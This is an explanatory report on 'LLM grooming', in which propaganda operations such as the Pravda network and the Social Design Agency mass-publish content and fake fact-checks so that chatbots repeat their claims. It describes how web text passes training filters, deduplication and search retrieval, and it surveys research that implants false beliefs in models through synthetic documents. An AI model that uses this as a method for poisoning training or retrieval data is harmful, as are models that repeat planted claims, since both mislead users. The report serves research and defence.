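# Planting claims in AI models through mass-published propaganda, fact-checks and debunking content

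## How a claim on the web reaches a chatbot's answer

LLM grooming means publishing web content to make large language models (LLMs) repeat a narrative. A language model is a system that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini on these models, and often let them search the web while they answer. Anyone who publishes text online may therefore influence a chatbot's answers, either because a developer trains a model on the text or because a search retrieves it when a user asks a question. Propaganda operations appear to be trying both. Much of their output asserts false claims directly, but some of it takes the form of fact-checks, and honest fact-checkers also repeat false claims to refute them. It is an open question whether a model can pick up a claim from a page that denies it, since the page still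 contains the words of the claim.

The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which the Washington-based American Sunlight Project published in February 2025. It examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state and Telegram content in many languages. The sites had no search function, poor formatting and very few visitors, so the researchers concluded that their most likely audience was search-engine crawlers and the programs that collect training text. They distinguished grooming from ordinary search-engine optimisation by its malign intent, and from data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data to disrupt its output, by its greater covertness. However, bad web design is only indirect evidence of intent, and the American Sunlight Project offered two other explanations that could be true at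 the same time. The network might aim to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources come across its content, or to exploit the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have seen repeatedly. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots, applies the term to both training data and search indexes, and counts grooming as a form of data poisoning.

### The training route

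The training route starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that releases a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages they may visit, and prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's link structure. The raw archive files never change once written, so if a publisher later corrects or deletes a page, the earlier version stays in the older crawls.

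The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for its Olmo 3 family of models, so outsiders can follow the next steps in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, the latest from December 2024. Software first extracted the readable text from the page code. Filters then removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Three rounds of deduplication removed exact copies, near-copies and passages that recur across different pages, which left 9.7 billion. Finally, a classifier scored each document for quality, and the developers discarded low-scoring text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times. The resulting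 mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number. Web pages supplied 76% of its tokens, the units of text that a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word.

None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. The Olmo 3 quality classifier was trained with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones, so it favors text written in the style of the good examples. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company JD.com, however, lists factual accuracy among the qualities its filtering models score, though these scores are limited by what the models know. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data for state propaganda, which to the best of its developers' knowledge nobody had done before in language-model training.

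Deduplication matters for an operation that relies on volume. If a hundred sites carry the same article, a pipeline like Olmo 3's will keep roughly one copy. But the method compares wording, so versions in different words or languages count as separate documents. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that outsiders do not know which developers would remove the network's duplicates.

Developers use the surviving text for pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual text more probable. These parameters are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and each document's influence spreads across them and mixes with that of the other documents. Developers then train the model more briefly on selected material. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens, much of it questions and answers written by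 other models. JD.com's developers likewise had web passages rewritten as question-and-answer pairs. A claim can therefore reach a model in new words, and the rewriting may lose some of its original framing. Finally, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by finetuning it on example conversations and preferences between answers, and with reinforcement learning.

### The retrieval route

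The retrieval route does not change the model's parameters. According to Google, the model behind its AI search features turns the user's question into several related searches. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, might also produce searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The ordinary ranking system picks pages from the search index, and the model uses them to write an answer with links. A page outside the index cannot appear. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two routes, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, and a site's owner can allow one and block the other.

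A company that discovers a propaganda site can stop using it in search at once, and the next answer will draw on other pages. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) notes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that blacklisting a domain works against poisoned search results but has no equivalent for text that has already shaped a model's parameters. The parameters contain no entry for the domain that an engineer could delete. A developer can remove the text from the training corpus, but this helps only the next model. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix. That is slightly overstated, since further finetuning can also change what a model asserts, though it counteracts the old text's influence without removing the text. Retraining is slow and expensive. The larger Olmo 3 model, which is small by commercial standards, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors,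 at an estimated cost of $2.75 million.

The same delay also slows the propagandist. Text that goes online today cannot affect a model whose crawl has already ended, but a search engine may pick it up within days. Answers based on search results can also change quickly. For *Taming the Machines*, Anna Andreyeva asked four chatbots about an invented story from November 2025, in which Ukrainian investigators found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of President Zelensky. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, confirmed the story and cited sites in the Pravda network. A week later, it described the story as an unverified rumour. Newer search results are a likely reason, but with only one pair of answers, the change could also be due to chance.

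Blocking a site is also easier than blocking a claim. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that the network keeps adding domains and that the falsehoods it republishes remain available from their original sources.

### What it means for a model to believe a claim

Researchers often write that a model "believes" something. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use this to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the fact. The word describes a tendency to answer and reason as if a claim were true across varied questions, and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. The questions need to vary because a model may repeat a sentence when a user asks about it directly but not use it when answering other questions.

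Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned this idea into a set of tests. They trained models on generated documents that all treated one false claim as true, a method called synthetic document finetuning. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In the most direct test, the researchers asked the model an open question about the claim. In the indirect tests, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether the model would stand by the claim when challenged, the researchers either told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

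The tests sometimes give conflicting results. A model that had learned a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and a study that asks only direct questions may overestimate or underestimate it. Belief also depends on how the claim reaches the model. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the model's instructions, the model used it readily in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, whereas models finetuned on the documents mostly held on to it. This suggests that retrieval produces shallower belief than training, although instructions written to persuade a model differ from a page of search results.

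Sutradhar and Roger note that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that has absorbed a fact from one that has learned to go along with it, so they also examined the model's internal activity. They counted an answer as a failure if the model named its prompt as the source of the fact. For someone using a chatbot, whether the answer attributes a claim to a source matters more than whether the model has absorbed the claim or is going along with it. "The bridge was sabotaged" tells a reader something quite different from "one website reports that the bridge was sabotaged", and only the first is a sign that the model believes the claim.

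### One claim in four forms

Suppose a bridge collapses in the invented town of Tarnholt, and inspectors trace the collapse to corroded steel. A propagandist wants people to believe that foreign saboteurs cut the cables. The false claim could appear online in any of the following forms.

| Form | Example | Role of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "Foreign saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge." | A fact, with nothing against it |
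| Honest fact-check | "Did foreign saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge? No. Inspectors traced the collapse to corroded steel." | A claim that the writer repeats and then denies |
| Fake fact-check | "Fake: corroded steel brought down the Tarnholt bridge. True: foreign saboteurs cut the cables." | The correction, while the true report takes the place of the falsehood |
| News item about the controversy | "Politicians clashed on Tuesday over whether foreign saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge. Inspectors blame corroded steel." | One side of a dispute |

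All four contain the words "foreign saboteurs cut the cables". Only the surrounding words differ, sometimes by as little as a "no" or a "whether". A real fact-check may repeat the claim several times, in its headline, in quotations from social media and in its summary. If little else has been published about the bridge (search researchers call this a "data void"), the refutation may even be a crawler's main source for the claim.

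The honest and the fake fact-check have the same layout and almost the same vocabulary, so a filter that scores style can hardly distinguish them. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inspectors found or who published the page. A fake fact-check can also leave out the sabotage story and merely label the inspectors' report false, which spreads doubt about the truth without planting an alternative.

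The framing that marks a claim as false is also easier to lose than the claim itself. Many fact-checkers display their verdict as a coloured stamp, and if the stamp is only an image, it disappears when software extracts the text. A search tool that passes an excerpt to the model may include the claim and cut the denial. Even when the whole text survives, pretraining on it makes both the claim and its denial more probable in that context, and only experiments can show which of them affects the model's answer when a question is worded differently.

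### The three links

The tactic requires three steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next: an operation must publish the text, the text must reach the model by one of the two routes, and it must change the model's answers.

Leaked plans and investigations of websites can show how much an operation publishes online and sometimes who runs it. They provide less evidence of its purpose unless the planners wrote that down.

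The evidence on whether text reaches a model differs between training and retrieval. For training, researchers search web archives and open training corpora, or give a model the first sentence of a planted article and see whether it completes the rest. DFRLab cautions that inclusion in Common Crawl does not guarantee inclusion in any particular model's training data. For retrieval, the links in a chatbot's answer show at least some of the pages that the search returned. Propagandists can also plant text on sites they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines automated comments posted on other people's pages so that crawlers will collect them and models will eventually be trained on them. A blocklist of propaganda domains would miss these comments.

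The change in answers is the hardest link to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the model would have answered otherwise. In training experiments and laboratory tests of search, researchers can run the same model with and without the false text, but they also choose the amount of text and the conditions. Audits of public chatbots cover the products people actually use, but researchers have no untouched version for comparison. A false answer there might come from planted text, an older source of the same story, or the model generating it without a source. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most of the false answers in its audit to gaps in reliable coverage, and argues that such claims appear only when a user asks a very specific question about a neglected topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

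Each method covers only part of the chain, so the most informative research combines several. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which reports six studies of state-coordinated media. They looked for this material in open training corpora, tested its effect in pretraining experiments, then audited commercial models and compared results across countries.

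## Leaked plans and investigations of propaganda sites written for machines

Much of the evidence on mass publication concerns the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 as part of an operation it called Portal Kombat. According to the American Sunlight Project's summary of the French findings, the agency began with five sites that targeted European countries and had published more than 150,000 articles in less than three months. VIGINUM attributed them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In 2025 the EU sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, but the sites kept publishing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) puts the network at more than 150 websites in over eighty languages. The sites target countries, organisations such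 as NATO, leaders such as Emmanuel Macron, and speakers of particular languages, including Basque.

The network writes nothing of its own and uses software to copy and translate material from other sources. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* lists the outlets that the articles cite most often: the news agencies TASS (136,000 articles) and RIA Novosti (99,000), then Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. These five account for at most 437,000 of the 3.7 million articles in the dataset. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based think tank, found that most of the material comes from Telegram, which fits these figures.

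A story from February 2026 shows how the copying works. The website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station, carried a short item about a phone call in which President Zelensky supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. Nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites posted the story on 3 February, in a total of eleven languages.

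The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is extrapolated from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the network's 97 distinct sites at random, counted the articles each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025, and scaled the average of 213 up to the whole network and a full year. The site aimed at Guinea-Bissau published three articles, while the Serbian-language one published 1,112, more than the other nine combined. Without the Serbian site, the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the researchers thought their total was probably too low.

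Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) soon repeated the estimate without its caveats. It attributes to the American Sunlight Project the statement that more than 3.6 million articles "were published last year" and found their way into Western chatbots. The organisation had not counted the articles published in 2024 or traced any of them into a chatbot. The counts of actual articles are running totals, with 3.7 million in DFRLab's dataset and about 6 million by November 2025 according to ISD. ISD describes the network as releasing a new piece every few seconds; one every four seconds would come to about 21,600 a day.

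### Who the sites are for

Hardly anyone visits the sites directly. The American Sunlight Project found that the site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' home pages, half had eight subscribers or fewer, and the largest had 864. The network's twelve working accounts on X had between 18 and 57 followers each, and all followed one another. Machine translation errors went uncorrected, such as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian spelling of BRICS.

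The researchers inferred from this that the intended readers were programs. Russian propagandists know how to attract people, since RT's own sites are well designed and RT spent heavily on reaching Americans through the media company Tenet Media. On this argument, an operation that publishes thousands of articles a day without trying to attract human readers must have another aim. The researchers added that VIGINUM had found search-engine optimisation on the sites, and that the wider Portal Kombat network had amplified material from CopyCop, a Russian operation that generates articles with language models.

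The inference holds only if TigerWeb could have built better sites and chose not to. A small contractor with a translation program might produce the same clumsy pages for lack of money or interest, since each additional article costs almost nothing. The search-engine optimisation is also ambiguous, because a page that ranks highly reaches people who use search engines as well as chatbots that search the web, and site owners were optimising pages for search long before chatbots existed.

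The American Sunlight Project also pointed to timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a footnote in the same report gives early 2022 as the founding date, and ISD gives 2014, probably because it includes the operation's older sites aimed at Russia and Ukraine. If the copying began before most people had heard of chatbots, its original purpose must have been something other than influencing them, although the operators could have adopted that purpose later.

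One such purpose is to get around sanctions. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and later restricted other Russian outlets, including RIA Novosti and Lenta. DFRLab describes the Pravda sites as a way for such outlets to reach foreign audiences again, because the sites republish the same articles under a domain that internet providers do not block. Sites with this purpose need to be numerous and multilingual but need no original content, and these same features suggest a machine audience.

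The launch dates of new sites also suggest that they were meant for human readers. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) records two new Russian-language sites, aimed at Georgia and Armenia, that appeared two months before Georgia's parliamentary election of October 2024. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* describes a similar expansion before that year's European Parliament elections. Text published two months before a vote is almost certainly too late to influence it through model training, but voters could still find the text through search.

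The low visitor numbers also leave out people who encounter the material through other sites. ISD found 919 websites outside the network that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source, including articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Only 3% identified it as part of a Russian operation. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language versions of Wikipedia, with by far the most in the Russian and Ukrainian versions. Writers evidently find the articles when they search for topics that few others have covered, and readers then see the claims in a source they trust more.

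A fact-checker who links directly to a Pravda page may also make that page easier to find through search engines. According to ISD, search engines treat a link as a sign of trust and relevance even if the linking page refutes the article. ISD did not measure how much such links affect search results.

These explanations are compatible, since an operator could pursue several aims at once with the same effort. DFRLab has become more confident about one of them. In an April 2026 study that found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, it wrote that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain language models. The finding shows that crawlers collect the pages, but they collect most things on the open web, so it is weak evidence of what TigerWeb intended.

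The clearest public statement of such an aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow. The Decoder reports that he told a conference there that the more diverse such information is, the more it influences the training of future AI. Dougan ran fake news websites for Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation group, from at least late 2023 until late 2024, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists. It does not reveal TigerWeb's reasons, and no internal documents explaining them have come to light.

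### The Social Design Agency's plans

Such documents do exist for another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions. In 2024 an FBI agent stated in an affidavit that Russia's presidential administration had "direction and control" of the firm. Journalists at Delfi Estonia obtained a new set of its internal files and shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and other outlets. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) presented the main findings in May. In June, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) described the 73 files Bloomberg reviewed, which date from May 2023 to April 2026.

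Most of the leak concerns other things, such as vandalism in Paris meant to look like the work of extremists and invented scandals about politicians. The plans for AI systems appear in a file called "Projects 2026", which lists eight projects with monthly targets. Two of them, for Germany and Armenia, are "self-populating knowledge bases", online encyclopedias copied from Wikipedia. According to an English translation, the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, staff on the German project were to edit 100 articles, make 100 graphics for them and carry out 200 search promotions each month. The remaining target was "'Training' 6 AI platforms on the edited articles — 500 per month." The Armenian project has identical targets.

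This is written evidence of intent, which the Pravda network's websites cannot provide, but the line is hard to interpret. Bloomberg summarised it as a plan to train six platforms a month. But in the translation, six is the number of platforms, and the monthly total is 500 of something the plan does not name. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, a summary of reporting by the German news site T-Online, gives 500 as the number of articles staff would edit, but the plan's figure for edited articles is 100.

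The word "training" is in quotation marks, and an outside firm cannot train ChatGPT or Gemini in the technical sense. The agency may have meant that it would publish the articles and wait for crawlers to collect them, or that employees would repeatedly enter the articles into chatbot conversations. A quota of 500 a month fits conversations better, because a publisher cannot count how often a developer trains on its pages. These conversations would affect other users only if the developer later trained on them.

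Bloomberg reported that the agency had created 200,000 web pages for the German project. According to the translation, the servers were running and the database already held more than 200,000 pages, but the content was still "being assembled". It is unclear whether the public could visit any of the pages, because the plan does not name the site. If the agency edited 100 articles a month, it would alter 1,200 in a year, or about 0.6% of the total. The rest of the encyclopedia would remain an ordinary copy, which would make the altered entries look more trustworthy.

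Copying on this scale may be a poor way to get claims into a model's training data. Deduplication would probably remove one of two articles that differ by only a few sentences, and the one kept might be Wikipedia's original. A search engine could still return the altered page, however, and the plan sets a separate monthly target for promoting the edited articles in search.

The Armenian project got far enough for outsiders to examine it. A separate proposal, dated 14 April 2026 in its metadata, described a clone that would include invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors were to track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there. The agency expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months and wanted to host the site in Turkey to hide its Russian origin. Baker and Bengani found three sites, all registered in January, that contained pages on Armenia copied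 from Russian-language Wikipedia. On one of them, the article on the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. That site's hosting company had an office in Turkey. The sites' provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of the agency's campaigns, decisively won Armenia's parliamentary election.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. This suggests Armenians probably wouldn't adopt such a site, but a crawler might still collect it. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, was more worried about languages with fewer speakers, for which AI companies may not have enough specialists to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

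The plan also includes a sham think tank. An English-language website called the World Center for Strategic Studies went online this spring, and the agency intended to add German, French and Spanish versions. Each was to publish fifty pieces a month that reworked or summarised reports from respected institutes "on topics favorable to us". One such piece summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, a conclusion absent from the original. A person or search tool looking for commentary on the paper could find the distorted version alongside the original. The plan sets targets that mention AI platforms only for the two encyclopedias, not for the think tank. Most of the other projects consist of articles, videos and social media posts for people.

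### How far the files can be trusted

Most of the files carry no SDA logo, so the reporters needed other ways to check them. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they believed the files were genuine, partly because the proposals resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. Bloomberg also checked 42 websites that appeared in leaked screenshots of a content management system. Historical records of the domain name system, which links web addresses to servers, confirmed that all 42 had existed and that almost all had shared one Russian server address, which also appears in the leaked documents. Those records would have been difficult to fake.

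This check establishes that the websites were real and connected, but it does not verify every plan in the files. Laine and colleagues caution that many documents have no clear author and could have come from the SDA, the presidential administration or elsewhere. Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told T-Online that he assumed the leak was genuine, while Germany's domestic intelligence service was still assessing it.

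The chats do at least show that the SDA's customer was the presidential administration. A user whom a leaked spreadsheet identifies as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official there, discusses funding and passes on approvals. In one message she is waiting for a decision from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The SDA was therefore writing for officials who could renew or cut its budget, which gave it good reason to promise a lot and report success.

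In one internal report, the agency claimed that an invented story about Zelensky buying his mother apartments in Dubai got 86 million views, 10 million of them from posts by 19 "project contractors". In another, it claimed 10.6 million views for a story about a French villa that Pashinyan had supposedly bought. Nobody outside the agency has confirmed these totals. Even if they are accurate, a view does not mean that anyone believed the story, and the agency also tracked how widely the debunks spread. Rid's earlier article on the files from the 2024 leak was titled "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

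The plan's targets count what employees do, such as articles edited and platforms "trained", but none measures whether chatbots' answers change. The agency could therefore meet its monthly quota without affecting any answers. It could also benefit from publicity about the attempt. According to a leaked message, one aim of such campaigns is to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and alarmed foreign reports about poisoned chatbots might serve that aim whether or not the method works.

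The files also contain no reliable information about TigerWeb, a separate company. They make it more plausible that the Pravda network has a similar purpose, since they show that at least one contractor working for the Kremlin thought AI systems were worth targeting. But the plan dates from January 2026, after a year of Western reports about LLM grooming, so the SDA may have taken the idea from that coverage.

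### A sham institute promoted with ChatGPT

On 25 August, two months after Bloomberg's report, OpenAI described an outwardly similar campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian.

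The institute's website, registered in February 2025, displayed a long list of eminent scholars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the list included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. One, on migration governance, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also published polemical reports on France, Germany and the United States, and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

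OpenAI's report does not indicate that the campaign was aimed at language models. The operators used one mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles and replies to users of the newsletter platform Substack. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the website. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, for people to read, although the full headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* places the misinformation "on ChatGPT". OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had repeated any of the institute's claims to other users.

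The campaign's reach was also modest. Typical posts got few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of the third category on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. This outside estimate is more credible than a contractor's report to its client, though OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it catches abuse early.

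It remains uncertain who was behind the Burke Institute. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute rejected a Le Monde account based on OpenAI's findings. OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Blau (2026), in *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, reports from the leaked files that the SDA had considered a similar research institute in Haifa, with Israeli founders and a budget of about $125,000 for the first six months. The SDA's stated reason was that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" for journalists and opinion leaders to quote. The files contain no sign that anyone set up the Haifa institute, and OpenAI does not link the Burke Institute to the SDA.

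OpenAI's evidence may also miss operators who want crawlers to collect their websites, because the company sees what people type into ChatGPT, and these operators don't need to mention that aim to a chatbot. OpenAI presents the copying of academic articles as an attempt to make the website look more legitimate. The articles might make a site look more credible to search engines as well as to human visitors, but copying them would also make sense if the operators only wanted to impress people.

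## Operations that use or provoke fact-checks

Propagandists can also exploit the credibility of fact-checkers. Some publish propaganda in the form of a fact-check. Others send fact-checkers fabricated stories and ask them to investigate. If a fact-checker publishes an honest refutation, the story appears on a reputable site. Leaked files show that the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow contractor behind "Projects 2026", treated refutations of its stories as evidence of success.

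### Fake fact-checks

The Telegram channel War on Fakes appeared on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had 161 subscribers at the end of its first day and more than 625,000 within two weeks, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). By May it had over 700,000. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) counted at least eight related Telegram channels, most of them for particular regions such as Belgorod and Crimea, and websites in several languages. Eurozine's *Weaponized OSINT* puts the output at about two dozen posts a day. That is far fewer than the Pravda network's thousands, but people actually read these posts. TIME reports that the channel was soon averaging 20 million views a day and that Russian government accounts cited it widely.

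War on Fakes called itself objective and did not say who ran it. According to TIME, the British technology firm Logically identified the man behind it as Timofey Vasiliev, a former journalist who had worked with organisations tied to the Kremlin.

War on Fakes posts look like ordinary fact-checks, with "FAKE" stamped across images in red. The Moscow Times (2023) describes one "exclusive" that blamed a Ukrainian air-defence missile for destroying a building, and supported this with dashcam footage and a diagram full of trigonometry. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes another post, which said that Ukrainians were using professional actors to stage images of dead soldiers and ruined cities, and that the actor Sean Penn was helping under cover of making a documentary. This claim is much broader than the false one about a single building, because anyone who believes it has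 a reason to dismiss any photograph of the war.

The American fact-checker PolitiFact reviewed the site's articles in August 2022 and found them to be disinformation. The US Justice Department later seized the English-language site, but the Russian one kept running, according to the encyclopedia entry *War on Fakes*.

The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) is a more official venture, founded by the Russian state news agency TASS, an organisation called ANO Dialog, and a media training body. They presented it at a Moscow forum in November 2024 and opened its website on 8 April 2025. The European Alliance of News Agencies suspended TASS in 2022 for failing to provide unbiased news, according to *Putin’s new plan to undermine fact-checking* from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). The EU and the United States have sanctioned ANO Dialog over disinformation campaigns that include Doppelgänger,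 which imitates the websites of real news outlets.

According to Euronews (2025), the close resemblance between the GFCN's name and that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the established professional body, is unlikely to be a coincidence. The GFCN is much smaller. TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news* mentions journalists and investigators "from 30 countries" in one line and "more than 30 foreign journalists and investigators" in another. When the Australian fact-checkers of AAP looked at the participants page, it listed 26 experts, many of them prominent pro-Kremlin commentators. According to AAP's article in the Shepparton News, the IFCN had 179 active member organisations, which must meet standards of transparency and independence. Fact-checkers responded mainly by publicising who was behind the GFCN. DW reports objections from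 the fact-checking sites Facta and Maldita, and the Ukrainian site StopFake described the network as an attempt to neutralise the work of real fact-checkers.

Not everything on such a site is false. According to TASS, the GFCN also publishes practical instructions for verifying photos, videos and quotations. Accurate checks can also serve propaganda. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime drew attention to AI-altered protest images and presented them as proof that the protests themselves were staged. Only their conclusion was false, so a filter that tested each statement separately could approve most of such an article.

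### Requests to check planted fakes

In January 2024, the news agency AFP and the activist group Antibot4Navalny described a campaign on X that they called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. Its accounts repeatedly asked journalists and fact-checkers to verify stories that the campaign had invented. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a joint investigation by Reset Tech and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that the operators were also sending these requests by email.

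The operators first make a fake, typically a short video with the logo of a real news outlet or a photograph edited to show anti-Ukrainian graffiti. One video, supposedly from the German broadcaster BR24, claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen tropical fish from the Berlin aquarium where he worked, eaten them and ended up in hospital. Russian-language Telegram channels post the fake, and pro-Kremlin websites, including some in the Pravda network, pick it up. Two or three accounts then post it on X, according to VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024), and 30 to 45 minutes later a few others begin to share it in replies to the chosen targets, on average one reply every 45 seconds. Finally, people posing as concerned citizens send emails from Gmail accounts, with subject lines such as "Please check" and links to the earlier posts.

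VIGINUM counted at least 90 such rounds from September 2023, each aimed at 50 to 150 targets, and more than 500 targeted X accounts in all. Atanasova and colleagues put the number of targeted organisations at over 800, in more than 75 countries, and collected 221 emails that 20 organisations had received. Much of the work was probably manual. The emails came on weekdays and stopped for a long holiday weekend in May, and VIGINUM found mistakes that software would be unlikely to make, such as messages to an account called "unclelobs", apparently mistaken for the French magazine Le Nouvel Obs.

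The operation continued after its exposure. By June 2025, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients. That total is almost exactly 700 times 240, so it is probably an upper limit that assumes every recipient got every email. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the campaign has targeted German state elections since June 2026.

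It is less clear who runs the operation. VIGINUM found no technical evidence linking the accounts on X to whoever produced the fakes. The security company Recorded Future (2024) judged that the operation probably shares organisation or methods with Doppelgänger, because their techniques and target audiences overlap.

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that the operators alerted fact-checkers to waste their time and to gain publicity, even from articles that debunked the story. Their best evidence is an exchange from February 2024. A journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV had replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". This request fits the publicity motive, but a real concerned citizen might have asked the same thing, so the sender may only have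 been keeping up that pretence. VIGINUM emphasised different aims, judging that the campaign probably sought to discredit the media and fact-checkers it targeted while promoting content that served Russian interests.

For a sample of about 50 of the operation's fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and by news media reporting on the debunks, or about five per fake. Some fakes attracted dozens of articles because fact-checkers repeated each other's work. The study did not compare these fakes with ones the operators sent to no one, so it cannot show how many of the articles were caused by the operators' requests for fact-checks.

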